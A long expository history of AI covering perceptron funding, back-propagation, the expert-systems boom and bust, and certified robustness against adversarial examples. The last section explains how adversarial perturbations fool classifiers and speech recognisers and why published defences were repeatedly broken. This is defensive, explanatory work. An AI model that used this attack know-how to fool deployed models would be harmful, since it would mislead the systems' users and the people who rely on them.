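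Rosenblatt had trouble getting money even before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA provided about three-quarters of American AI funding in the decade from 1964, and concentrated it on symbolic AI at a few universities. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book, and thought this was because he didn't promise practical results. Rosenblatt also had no security clearance, because of his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War.

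Richard O'Brien, the head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, gave a different account in a memorial speech. He said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until Congress restricted military research through the Mansfield Amendment, after which the money "melted like summer snow". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though O'Brien may have been counting grants for the rats and other projects. The book did not cause the loss of money in either account.

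These are recollections, many from 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again and the people who had left had some reason to justify their decision. But the interviewees agree on the order of events, and Nilsson wrote at the time, in 1965, that no efficient method existed for training several layers, which supports their central point.

Olazaran's explanation is sociological. He argues that the mathematics did not compel researchers to abandon neural networks, and that Minsky and Papert won because symbolic AI, ARPA and the digital computer greatly strengthened their position. This explains why Rosenblatt had so little backing, but it underrates a technical failure that Olazaran himself documents. Widrow had good reason to continue his research, and he stopped because he couldn't get it to work. Liu puts the technical problem first, writing that connectionism "died in the 60s from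 technical limits to scaling" and returned when a new algorithm removed them. Liu's account fits the departures of Widrow and SRI better.

The book probably did more to discourage people from entering the field afterwards. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered indifference and hostility from Minsky and Papert. Minsky exaggerated when he claimed in 1981 that ten years had gone by without another significant paper on the subject. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and others did important work in the 1970s, but much of the research moved from AI towards psychology and neuroscience.

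### Back-propagation and the revival

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method for training hidden units, called back-propagation. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth S-shaped function *f*, so that a small change in any weight makes a small, calculable change in the output. One can then trace the error backwards through the network. If *s<sub>k</sub>* is the sum that reaches output unit *k*, that unit's share of the blame is

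*δ<sub>k</sub>* = (*t<sub>k</sub>* − *o<sub>k</sub>*) *f* ′(*s<sub>k</sub>*)

and a hidden unit *j* receives blame from all the units it feeds, in proportion to the weights *w<sub>kj</sub>* that connect them:

*δ<sub>j</sub>* = *f* ′(*s<sub>j</sub>*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>kj</sub>* *δ<sub>k</sub>*

Each weight then changes by the product of *η*, the error assigned to the unit it leads to, and the signal it carries. This generalises the rule Widrow and Hoff found in 1960. Paul Werbos had described the same idea in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis, but hardly anyone noticed.

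Back-propagation was slow. One small network needed 2,232 presentations to learn XOR, and another needed 45,200 to learn parity for four inputs. In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert asked whether that result was good or bad. They argued that back-propagation was a form of hill-climbing, a search that always takes the next small improvement, and that such methods deteriorate on large problems. They also pointed out that nobody had a theory of which problems it could solve. This time their criticism discouraged few researchers.

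One reason was NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to pronounce English text. It took seven letters at a time as input and output a sound for the middle one. After about 12 hours of training on 1,024 words, it reached 95 percent accuracy on them, and 78 percent on a passage it had not seen. DECtalk, a commercial program with hand-written rules, did better, but NETtalk took only a summer to develop. DECtalk took about 15 years, though D. Klatt, on whose work it was based, said the comparable part took three.

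The boom that followed is easier to measure than the first, which Minsky described at different times as involving a hundred groups and thousands of projects. Olazaran cites a study of publications which found that the number of neural network researchers grew from about 200 to 1,200, with the fastest growth between 1986 and 1988. A meeting at Snowbird, Utah, drew 160 people in 1986, and a conference in San Diego the next year drew 1,500, along with 25 companies selling products. Widrow went to Snowbird after two decades away. When a speaker mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963, Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody had recognised him.

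In October 1987 DARPA, the former ARPA, began a study of neural networks with Widrow as its director. The study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored the study, told a conference that the technology was more important than the atom bomb. DARPA approved only $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year, compared with $49 million in the proposal. One aim of the programme was to test neural networks against conventional methods, including symbolic AI, whose expert systems were then the main rival for funding. DARPA's deputy director of research admitted that the programme was a gamble, because no theory supported the belief that large networks would do well on large problems.

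The published study also repeated the legend that DARPA largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert pointed out that the perceptron could not solve XOR. By Denicoff's account, Rosenblatt had never managed to get DARPA money, so the agency had little funding to withdraw, at least in his case.

### The second loss of favour

Neural networks went out of fashion again, more quietly, during the 1990s. Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that the subfield had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. They recalled that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, the subfield's leading conference, had noticed that a paper with "neural networks" in the title was less likely to be accepted.

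Part of the trouble was that back-propagation worked poorly in networks with many layers. As it passes the error signal back, it multiplies the signal at every layer by the slope of the activation function, and the slope of the usual S-shaped function is never more than 1/4. Over ten layers, these slopes alone shrink the signal by a factor of at least a million, so the early layers hardly learn unless the weights are large enough to compensate. Networks with one or two hidden layers avoided this problem, but other methods often did as well or better on the small data sets of the time.

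The most successful of these was the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. It always finds the best boundary for a given set-up, whereas two runs of back-propagation can give different results. It also had a well-developed theory. Like Rosenblatt's machine, it has a single trainable layer on top of fixed features.

This retrenchment was milder than the one in the 1960s. Neural networks still read handwritten digits and played backgammon at an expert level, and many people who stopped calling their work "neural networks" stayed in machine learning. Most of the evidence for the decline concerns prestige and conference places, and there is little evidence of how much money the subfield lost.

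### Were decades lost?

Neural networks now dominate AI, so the years of neglect look like waste. Werbos had backpropagation in 1974, and it requires only mathematics that Widrow and Rosenblatt already had. If ARPA had spread its money a little more widely, someone might have discovered it, or noticed Werbos's work, ten years earlier.

The usual reply is that computers were too small. Yovits told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s because the means of building it didn't exist, and Denicoff doubted that more money would have made the difference. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues more generally that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its merits. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Ordinary processors performed operations one at a time, which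 suited symbolic programs. Neural networks need many simple operations at once, and became practical on a large scale only with graphics chips. A computer engineer commenting on Liu's essay adds that a network has to fetch all its weights to produce each output, while a conventional program can reuse a small piece of expensive silicon.

Another commenter there objected that the successful networks of the 1980s and 1990s were small. NETtalk had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, with 18,320 connections between them. It trained for 12 hours on a VAX, a common laboratory computer of the 1980s. If the IBM 704 that Rosenblatt used in 1958 was ten to thirty times slower, the same training would have taken between five and fifteen days on a machine that cost $2 million. That would have been expensive but possible, at least for a group with access to such a machine, though SRI's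 group had no computer for simulations until 1964.

If researchers had discovered back-propagation earlier, the field could well have reached its 1986 position a decade sooner. An earlier discovery is much less likely to have brought forward the breakthrough of 2012, when a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That network learned from more than a million labelled photographs collected from the web, and ran on graphics chips developed for video games. Hooker's argument suggests that better-funded neural network researchers might have pushed for parallel hardware sooner. But the market for games was far larger than any research budget, and the web did not exist in the 1970s.

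## Expert systems, 1980 to 1993

While most AI researchers were ignoring neural networks, symbolic AI had a boom of its own, and its main product was the expert system. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, led much of the early work. His group's DENDRAL, from the 1960s, deduced the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and its MYCIN, from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections. According to Haigh's column on the boom in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum has always maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules are enough to match a professional's decisions.

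Expert systems spread beyond universities in the early 1980s. In September 1983 the CBS Evening News reported that PROSPECTOR, a program containing the knowledge of nine geologists, had helped a company find molybdenum in Washington State. Roland describes companies luring students out of graduate school with salaries of $30,000. Peter Hart, one of PROSPECTOR's creators, remembered about one new expert-systems company appearing each week.

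### How an expert system reasons

An expert system has a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base contains facts and if-then rules, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them. MYCIN's engine worked backwards from possible conclusions. To determine whether a patient had a certain infection, it looked for rules with that conclusion and checked their conditions. If another rule could establish a condition, it tried that rule next, and if none could, it prompted the doctor for the information. Other systems worked forwards, applying rules to the known facts until they had a complete answer.

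Medical evidence is seldom conclusive, so MYCIN gave each rule and each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose one rule concludes from a bacterium's shape, its reaction to a stain and its growth without oxygen that it belongs to the group *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6. A second rule reaches the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, because the infection started in the abdomen. If both rules apply, the program combines them:

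*CF* = *CF*<sub>1</sub> + *CF*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *CF*<sub>1</sub>) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

The first rule, at 0.6, leaves a gap of 0.4 between the current belief and certainty. The second, at 0.5, closes half of that gap and raises the total to 0.8. The order of the rules doesn't matter, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8. A third rule at 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9, and more such rules would bring it closer to 1 but never past it. A rule counts for less if the doctor is unsure about its conditions. If the first rule's conditions held at only 0.7, it would contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

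This arithmetic is safe only if the two rules rely on separate evidence. If both depend on the same laboratory result, the second rule adds nothing and the certainty should stay at 0.6, but the program still reports 0.8. The formula also ignores how common each infection is. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh points out that such confidence estimates came from arbitrarily assigned values. The boom was nearly over by 1988, when Judea Pearl's book on Bayesian networks offered a sounder method that calculates probabilities from explicit assumptions about which facts depend on which.

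Collecting the rules was slow. Knowledge engineers interviewed a specialist, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that had led to it and went back to the specialist. Much expertise consists of habits that specialists find hard to put into words, as KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter* explains. MYCIN's first 475 rules took 20 person-years, according to Roland, or about 24 rules per person per year. Errors were also hard to trace. *Advanced Information Systems* describes TEIRESIAS, an expert system solely about MYCIN that helped doctors find and correct faulty rules.

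### XCON and the cost of keeping rules

The most famous commercial system was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers ordered Digital's VAX computers as lists of components, and technical editors had to check that each list was complete and decide how the parts fitted together. Small mistakes in such work were expensive. According to teaching notes from the University of Auckland, installations of other makers' computers waited weeks for a forgotten cable. Digital had already failed to automate the checking with conventional programs and was reluctant to pay for an expert system in 1978, so McDermott and a colleague offered to build a prototype first.

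By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. Digital claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system combined.

But Digital kept introducing new products, and every new part could require new rules. XCON's first version had 480 rules. About seven years later it had some 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. Changing one rule could interfere with another. A set of 480 rules contains about 115,000 pairs that could conflict, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but a maintainer can't easily tell which ones will.

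XCON's rules had to apply in a certain order, because some decisions about a computer's layout have to come before others, even though each rule was in principle a separate piece of knowledge that anyone could add or remove. One rule, translated into English in the Auckland notes, first checks that the program has reached the step of mounting options in containers. This condition keeps the rule from applying too early and doesn't test whether the parts fit. KubeDojo, drawing on a 1988 case study by Bernd Neumann, reports that developers found it increasingly hard to make the rules apply in the right order. Digital eventually designed a new language for XCON's successor, mainly to make the rules easier to maintain.

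By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even if each cost $150,000 a year, the total would have been less than $9 million, so XCON probably paid for itself if the claimed savings are even roughly right. But Digital processed many similar orders and employed many programmers. Haigh notes that few other companies could afford such a team, particularly when a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Customers who had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts had to hire these specialists to maintain the software.

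Expert systems also became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered, a flaw that Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, calls brittleness. A program that has rules only for infections can't recognise a case of poisoning, and may confidently name the bacterium that best fits the symptoms. A doctor would usually realise that something was wrong by drawing on the kind of general knowledge that Bar-Hillel had said a translating machine would need. Senator adds that even a correct answer was often of little use. Diagnosis, for example, is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saved little time.

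### Japan's challenge and the American response

Governments joined the boom largely because of Japan. In 1981 Japan's trade and industry ministry announced the Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 and aimed to build computers that could reason with knowledge. Its researchers used logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine searches for a proof that answers the user's question. They also designed computers with many processors to speed up the search.

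Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan might overtake the United States in computing, and Feigenbaum called for a national effort comparable to the space shuttle. He had a financial interest, having co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which later received government contracts for expert systems. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), a thesis on the companies of the period, credits the book with directing money into AI research but judges its warning about Japan unfounded. The Japanese project presented working prototypes in 1992 but no commercial products. Phillips reports that later writers gave several explanations for this, including excessive expectations and a lack of enthusiasm among Japanese researchers.

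Britain started its Alvey programme in 1983, ten years after the Lighthill report, with expert systems among its main subjects. The American response was Strategic Computing, through which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. DARPA justified the spending to Congress with three military applications: a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. All three required expert systems. Existing ones had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them per second, but DARPA planned for 30,000 rules at 12,000 per second.

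Faster computers might have provided the speed, but someone still had to write the rules. At MYCIN's pace, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA mainly hoped for a general-purpose tool that would work in any field once someone had loaded the right knowledge. Such tools, called shells, already existed in simple form. Feigenbaum's group had made one by removing the medical rules from MYCIN and keeping the inference engine. A better shell could shorten the programming but did little to speed up the interviews with specialists.

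Strategic Computing roughly tripled DARPA's annual support for AI, from $14 million to $44 million. DARPA gave the job of building the general tool to Teknowledge, which had no product yet, and to IntelliCorp, a struggling company that had started out selling genetic engineers access to software for planning gene-cloning experiments. Roland finds it remarkable that these were the best proposals DARPA had to choose from.

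### The 1984 panel

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel at its annual meeting in Austin, Texas, on whether the boom would end badly. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale (not XCON's John McDermott), described an "AI Winter". In his worst case, Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation both failed, every start-up went bankrupt and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said he did not think this, or even a milder version, very likely. Marvin Minsky is not among the speakers in the published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The usual account, which Wikipedia repeats, nevertheless says that he and Roger Schank warned business leaders there that enthusiasm was out of control, and that the industry began to collapse three years later.

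Schank, also from Yale, was more pessimistic. He expected the AI groups that large companies were setting up, often with people who had read a book on the subject, to disappoint their employers. The companies' presidents would then complain to senior defence officials, and research funding would suffer. He also repeated a complaint from someone at DARPA that the agency had more money than there were researchers to give it to. John McDermott disagreed with Schank's reasoning. He thought customers who expected too much would learn what the technology could do and keep using it. Ronald Ohlander, who ran DARPA's AI programmes, predicted that some companies would fail but that government funding would not fall and would probably grow.

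When an audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems besides XCON, John McDermott named several but admitted he didn't know how much their owners used most of them. A man from one of America's fifty largest companies said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI" to keep expectations down. This was at the height of the boom, well before the term became an embarrassment.

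The warning did not slow investment. Senator cites estimates of about $1 billion in commercial investment in 1985 alone. Federal spending on AI more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, by the National Research Council's count, which includes Strategic Computing. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986. An investor who had pulled out after hearing Schank would have been right about the outcome, but others would have kept putting more money in for another two or three years.

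### The companies and their machines

Some of the money went into hardware. Most AI programs used Lisp, a programming language that ran slowly on ordinary computers, so several companies sold workstations with processors designed for it. Two of these companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., grew out of MIT. Their machines also had excellent tools for programmers. But Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and once these could run AI software well enough, few customers had a reason to buy a special machine.

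Symbolics, which had once employed more than 1,000 people, laid off 225 of its remaining 640 workers in 1988. KubeDojo, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the company lost $24.8 million over nine months on revenue of $65.2 million. Its Lisp machines could have lost their market even if expert systems had fully succeeded, because customers would have run the systems on cheaper computers.

The software companies had different problems. Phillips interviewed more than twenty people connected with the industry and concluded that many founders were academics with little management experience who couldn't decide whether they were selling products or consulting. They sold tools to customers who didn't know how to use them, and their programs often didn't work with the customers' other systems. According to Senator, most of the expense of an expert system was in acquiring knowledge of its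 field, so customers wanted a finished system that included this knowledge. An empty shell saved them only the cheaper part of the work.

Teknowledge wrote its general tool, ABE, in Lisp, but General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted programs in the more widely used C. Teknowledge's second DARPA contract did not allow it to spend money on translating ABE into C. ABE was late and incomplete. The navy used it to build a prototype for comparing campaign strategies, but Teknowledge couldn't sell ABE commercially and went back to consulting. IntelliCorp improved its existing shell but did not achieve a general system either, and it too survived mainly by building custom systems for individual clients.

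Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of research laboratories at about the same time and were sold by start-ups with university connections. Database companies such as Oracle became very large because nearly every business could use their products with its existing staff. The market for expert systems, by contrast, was about a tenth of the predicted $4 billion, according to Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995).

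### DARPA's change of mind

The retrenchment reached DARPA in late 1987, when Jack Schwartz took over the office that funded AI. Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, believed that AI was possible in principle but that current methods would not work on larger problems. He wrote that year that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks rather than any general principle. He compared pursuing AI to rowing to the moon, and thought more money would not produce the missing ideas.

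At one hotel, Schwartz summoned the leaders of funded projects one at a time to a large dining hall. Each stood at the far end and had up to fifteen minutes to justify their funding. Carnegie Mellon's researchers showed him figures for three years of progress in speech recognition, robot navigation and language processing. He told them he saw no improvement at all, meaning no new ideas.

The effect on budgets appears in Roland's history:

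| Budget | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems programme in Schwartz's office | $5.2 million (1988) | $3 million (1990) | 42% |
| All AI and robotics in the office | $47 million (1987) | under $31 million (1989) | at least 34% |
| Strategic Computing | $132 million (1988) | under $100 million (1990) | at least 24% |

The expert systems programme had grown from $3.6 million in 1986. These figures cover only a single programme in one office of DARPA. The navy had its own AI laboratory, and IntelliCorp received another $2.8 million between 1985 and 1989 under a separate DARPA order that included money for military applications. Total US defence spending on expert systems must have been considerably larger, and it may not have followed the same trend.

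Expert systems lost proportionally more than AI as a whole, which fits Schwartz's low opinion of them. He increased spending on speech recognition and on Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle, and started a programme on neural networks, which were becoming popular again. His superiors later restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991. Some of the decline came from general cuts to the agency's budget since 1986 rather than from disappointment.

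Schank had predicted roughly this outcome, although the complaints he expected from company presidents don't appear in Roland's account. Schwartz was a sceptic before he arrived, but companies' failure to deliver products on time soured the mood in the computer industry just as he took office, and probably made his cuts easier to defend.

The researchers lowered their aims too. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the ABE project at Teknowledge, wrote the article on rule-based systems for an encyclopedia of AI. In the 1987 edition he put Strategic Computing's goal at 10,000 rules or more, well below the 30,000 in DARPA's original plan. In the 1992 edition he made no forecast of speed and wrote that the field still lacked a theory of how to enlarge rule-based systems without making them harder to understand.

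Strategic Computing ended gradually, without an announcement. DARPA's managers drafted but never released a plan for a second phase, in which AI would no longer have its own level in the programme. The agency moved on to high-performance computing.

### What became of the systems and the people

Gill used a telephone survey to follow up commercial expert systems from the early and mid-1980s, and traced a large part of those listed in a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and most of the rest had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. The main reasons were managerial. Users didn't accept a system, its developers left, the company's priorities changed, or nobody managed the transition from building the system to maintaining it. Gill found that most of the short-lived systems had not missed their technical or economic targets.

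This is the best evidence on what happened to the systems themselves, but a catalogue of applications probably includes more successes than a random sample would, since companies are less likely to publicise a program that never worked. People who answer a survey about a dead project may also prefer to blame a reorganisation rather than their own design. Some of the managerial reasons also have technical causes. Losing a developer, for example, matters much more when only that developer understands how several thousand rules interact. The survival rate of a third after five years is hard to judge without a comparable figure for ordinary business software of the time.

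Many expert systems never reached daily use. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) described their program, which turned astronomers' requests into detailed observing parameters, as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to become operational. They had an interest in making their system look unusual, but the man who asked for examples at the 1984 panel had also struggled to find any.

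The effect on people is harder to measure. Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Part of the fall came from salespeople and investors staying away. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared from universities or that established professors left in large numbers. Grants became harder to get, which mainly hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In Google's database of printed books, the phrase "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, but its use then fell even faster.

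During the 1990s, companies kept writing the kind of if-then rules used in expert systems but called them business logic. Rule processing also became a feature of database software and network security.

### Cyc

Cyc, a project begun during the boom, never scaled back its goal. Douglas Lenat, formerly of Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. In the mid-1980s he began encoding that knowledge in Cyc, whose name is short for "encyclopedia". He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, and that Cyc would then contain enough knowledge to acquire the rest from books and newspapers.

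MCC, a consortium of American companies formed to compete with Japan, sponsored Cyc. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but these look like figures for the whole consortium. With 400 people, Lenat would have finished the 2,000 person-years of work on Cyc in five years. When MCC began to fall apart in 1994, Cyc moved to a private company, which has developed and licensed it ever since.

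Cyc now has about 30 million rules, a thousand times as many as DARPA hoped for in its expert systems, though many of Cyc's are probably much simpler. It still can't learn everything else by reading. Haigh thinks one reason may be that a single consistent body of everyday knowledge proved impossible to build. Statements that are true in one context are often false in another, so the more Lenat's team added, the more exceptions and contradictions they had to sort out.

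Large language models now learn much of this everyday knowledge from text, but people cannot easily inspect or correct what the models have learned, and Lenat's method was attractive partly because it allowed this. Cyc survived because it found private customers and had a leader willing to spend decades on it. Neither fact shows that the original goal was achievable, but the project avoided the abrupt loss of staff and accumulated work that ended many of the systems in Gill's survey.

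## Certified robustness against adversarial examples, 2017 to 2026

In 2013, soon after neural networks took over image recognition, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could change a network's answer by altering a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. In the best-known case, a network recognises a photograph of a panda but labels it a gibbon once someone adds a faint pattern of noise. Speech recognisers have the same weakness. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a recording that people hear as a question about the time but a speech recogniser transcribes as an order to cancel a meeting. Attackers have also made eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, and stickers that make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit.

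The subfield of certified robustness grew quickly from about 2017. Its researchers wanted a mathematical proof that no attack of a given size could succeed, while many others proposed defences and tested them against the attacks they knew. The slides for Li, Xie and Li's *SoK Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* present certification as a way to end the arms race between attackers and defenders, with a "Guarantee of Safety".

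### How an attack works

An attacker uses the same kind of calculation as training does, but leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the error.

Tiny changes to each pixel can fool a network because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 784 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.05 or −0.05. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. If the signs of the shifts are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by only about 0.14. A network can therefore handle random noise well and still fail against noise designed to fool it.

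Researchers define what an attacker may do by setting a limit, ε, on the size of the change to an image and choosing how to measure that size. The ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit of 8/255, for example, lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

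### Why tested defences kept breaking

The most durable of the tested defences is adversarial training. Developers attack their own network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. But their attack may not find the worst possible change, so the network can be less accurate against a stronger attack.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google, specialised in finding better attacks on proposed defences. With two colleagues he examined the defences published at one leading conference in 2018, and found that most only made the attacker's calculation harder to carry out, without making networks more robust. Slightly different attacks worked. He then helped write a detailed guide to testing defences. Two years later he and three others picked thirteen newer defences that looked interesting, and broke all of them. Ten of the thirteen papers had at least tried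 to design an attack against their own method, which Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counted as progress. He was worried that the defences failed for the same reason as before, even though their inventors had argued at length that it did not apply.

Carlini blamed the incentives as well as the difficulty of the work. Someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely publish negative results. Each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred defences at a time, far more than the few experts could review, so some bad ones were bound to get through. He also thought reviewers rewarded overclaiming. They seemed to him to accept a defence only if its inventors claimed it worked against every kind of attacker, preferably with very high accuracy, and to reject good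 papers with carefully limited claims. In his view, nearly every paper that claimed to stop every kind of attacker was wrong.

This is one reviewer's impression, and he gave no count of rejected papers. The broken defences are better evidence, although he and his colleagues chose them because they found them interesting, not at random.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate for an input *x* and a radius ε is a proof that the network gives the same answer for every input *x*′ within a distance ε of *x*. In symbols, if *F*(*x*) is the network's answer,

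‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε implies *F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*)

The proof covers attacks nobody has invented yet. A method that never issues a false certificate is called sound. A sound method can still fail to certify a safe input, because its calculations are too crude or it runs out of time.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the method also finds a certificate. If a network's certified accuracy is 40 percent, no attack within the radius can push its accuracy on that test set below 40 percent. Accuracy measured under a particular attack is only a maximum for the network's worst-case accuracy, because another attack may lower it.

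Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exactly verifying the robustness of common neural networks is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take exponentially more time as the network grows. Practical methods therefore compute approximate bounds instead.

### Bounding the outputs layer by layer

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take, computes the range of each neuron in the first layer, and repeats this layer by layer through to the output. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the method certifies the input.

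Suppose a network has a single input, *x* = 0.5. Neuron A outputs 2*x*, neuron B outputs *x*, and the network labels the input "cat" if A − B is positive.

1. With ε = 0.1, *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and B between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest possible score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the answer "cat" is certain.
2. With ε = 0.2, A lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and B between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest score is now 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the method issues no certificate.

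The answer is in fact safe in both cases, because A − B always equals *x*, which never falls below 0.3. The method combined the lowest value of A with the highest value of B, although no single input produces both. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

Better methods track how each neuron depends on the input by enclosing its output between two straight lines. They can also split the problem into cases, according to whether each neuron's sum is positive or negative. The usual activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive one unchanged, so each neuron is simple once the sign is known. But 30 neurons with unknown signs give more than a billion combinations. Mangal and colleagues report that a leading method could need up to five minutes per image to settle at most 80 percent of cases on a small network.

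Developers get much better results when they train the network to be certifiable by including the computed bound in the error that training reduces. The crude intervals work better for this than the tighter bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier findings that tighter bounds make the training problem less smooth and so harder to solve. Its method, like the other leading ones, combines interval bounds with adversarial training.

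A related approach limits how sensitive each layer can be. A layer has Lipschitz constant *L* if no change to its input can alter its output by more than *L* times the size of the change. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a constant *K* for the whole network. For a network that chooses between two labels by the sign of its score *f*(*x*), the certified radius is then |*f*(*x*)|/*K*. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) emphasises that this takes a single run of the network. But the product can greatly overestimate the network's sensitivity. Ten layers with a constant of 2 give *K* = 1,024, even if no change to a real input is amplified that much. Designers avoid this by building layers that preserve distances, so that *K* stays at 1, but this restricts what the network can compute.

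### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works with almost any design. Several groups developed it around 2019. It replaces the network's answer with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.
2. Run the network on all the copies. The most common answer becomes the answer of the smoothed classifier.
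3. From the votes, calculate a cautious lower estimate *p<sub>A</sub>* of the probability of the winning label, and a cautious upper estimate *p<sub>B</sub>* of the probability of the runner-up.
4. The certified ℓ<sub>2</sub> radius is

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>B</sub>*))

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. If *σ* = 0.5, *p<sub>A</sub>* = 0.99 and *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.01, then Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is −2.326, so *R* = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. If the vote is less decisive, with *p<sub>A</sub>* = 0.80 and *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.15, *R* falls to 0.47.

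The formula works because moving the image a distance *r* shifts the cloud of noisy copies by only *r*, so the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the winning label's region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its probability then drops to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*) − *r*/*σ*), while the runner-up's rises to at most Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>B</sub>*) + *r*/*σ*). These two values are equal when *r* = *R*, so the winning label stays the same for any shift smaller than *R*.

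The guarantee is statistical, since a finite sample could be unrepresentative. Researchers usually accept a 0.1 percent chance of error, which limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 copies get the same label, *p<sub>A</sub>* can be set no higher than about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8*σ*. Doubling that radius without adding more noise would take hundreds of trillions of copies.

### The price in accuracy and computation

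More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it hides details the network uses to classify the picture. With *σ* = 0.5, the noise typically shifts each pixel by half the range from black to white. The network misclassifies more pictures, and its votes on the rest become less decisive.

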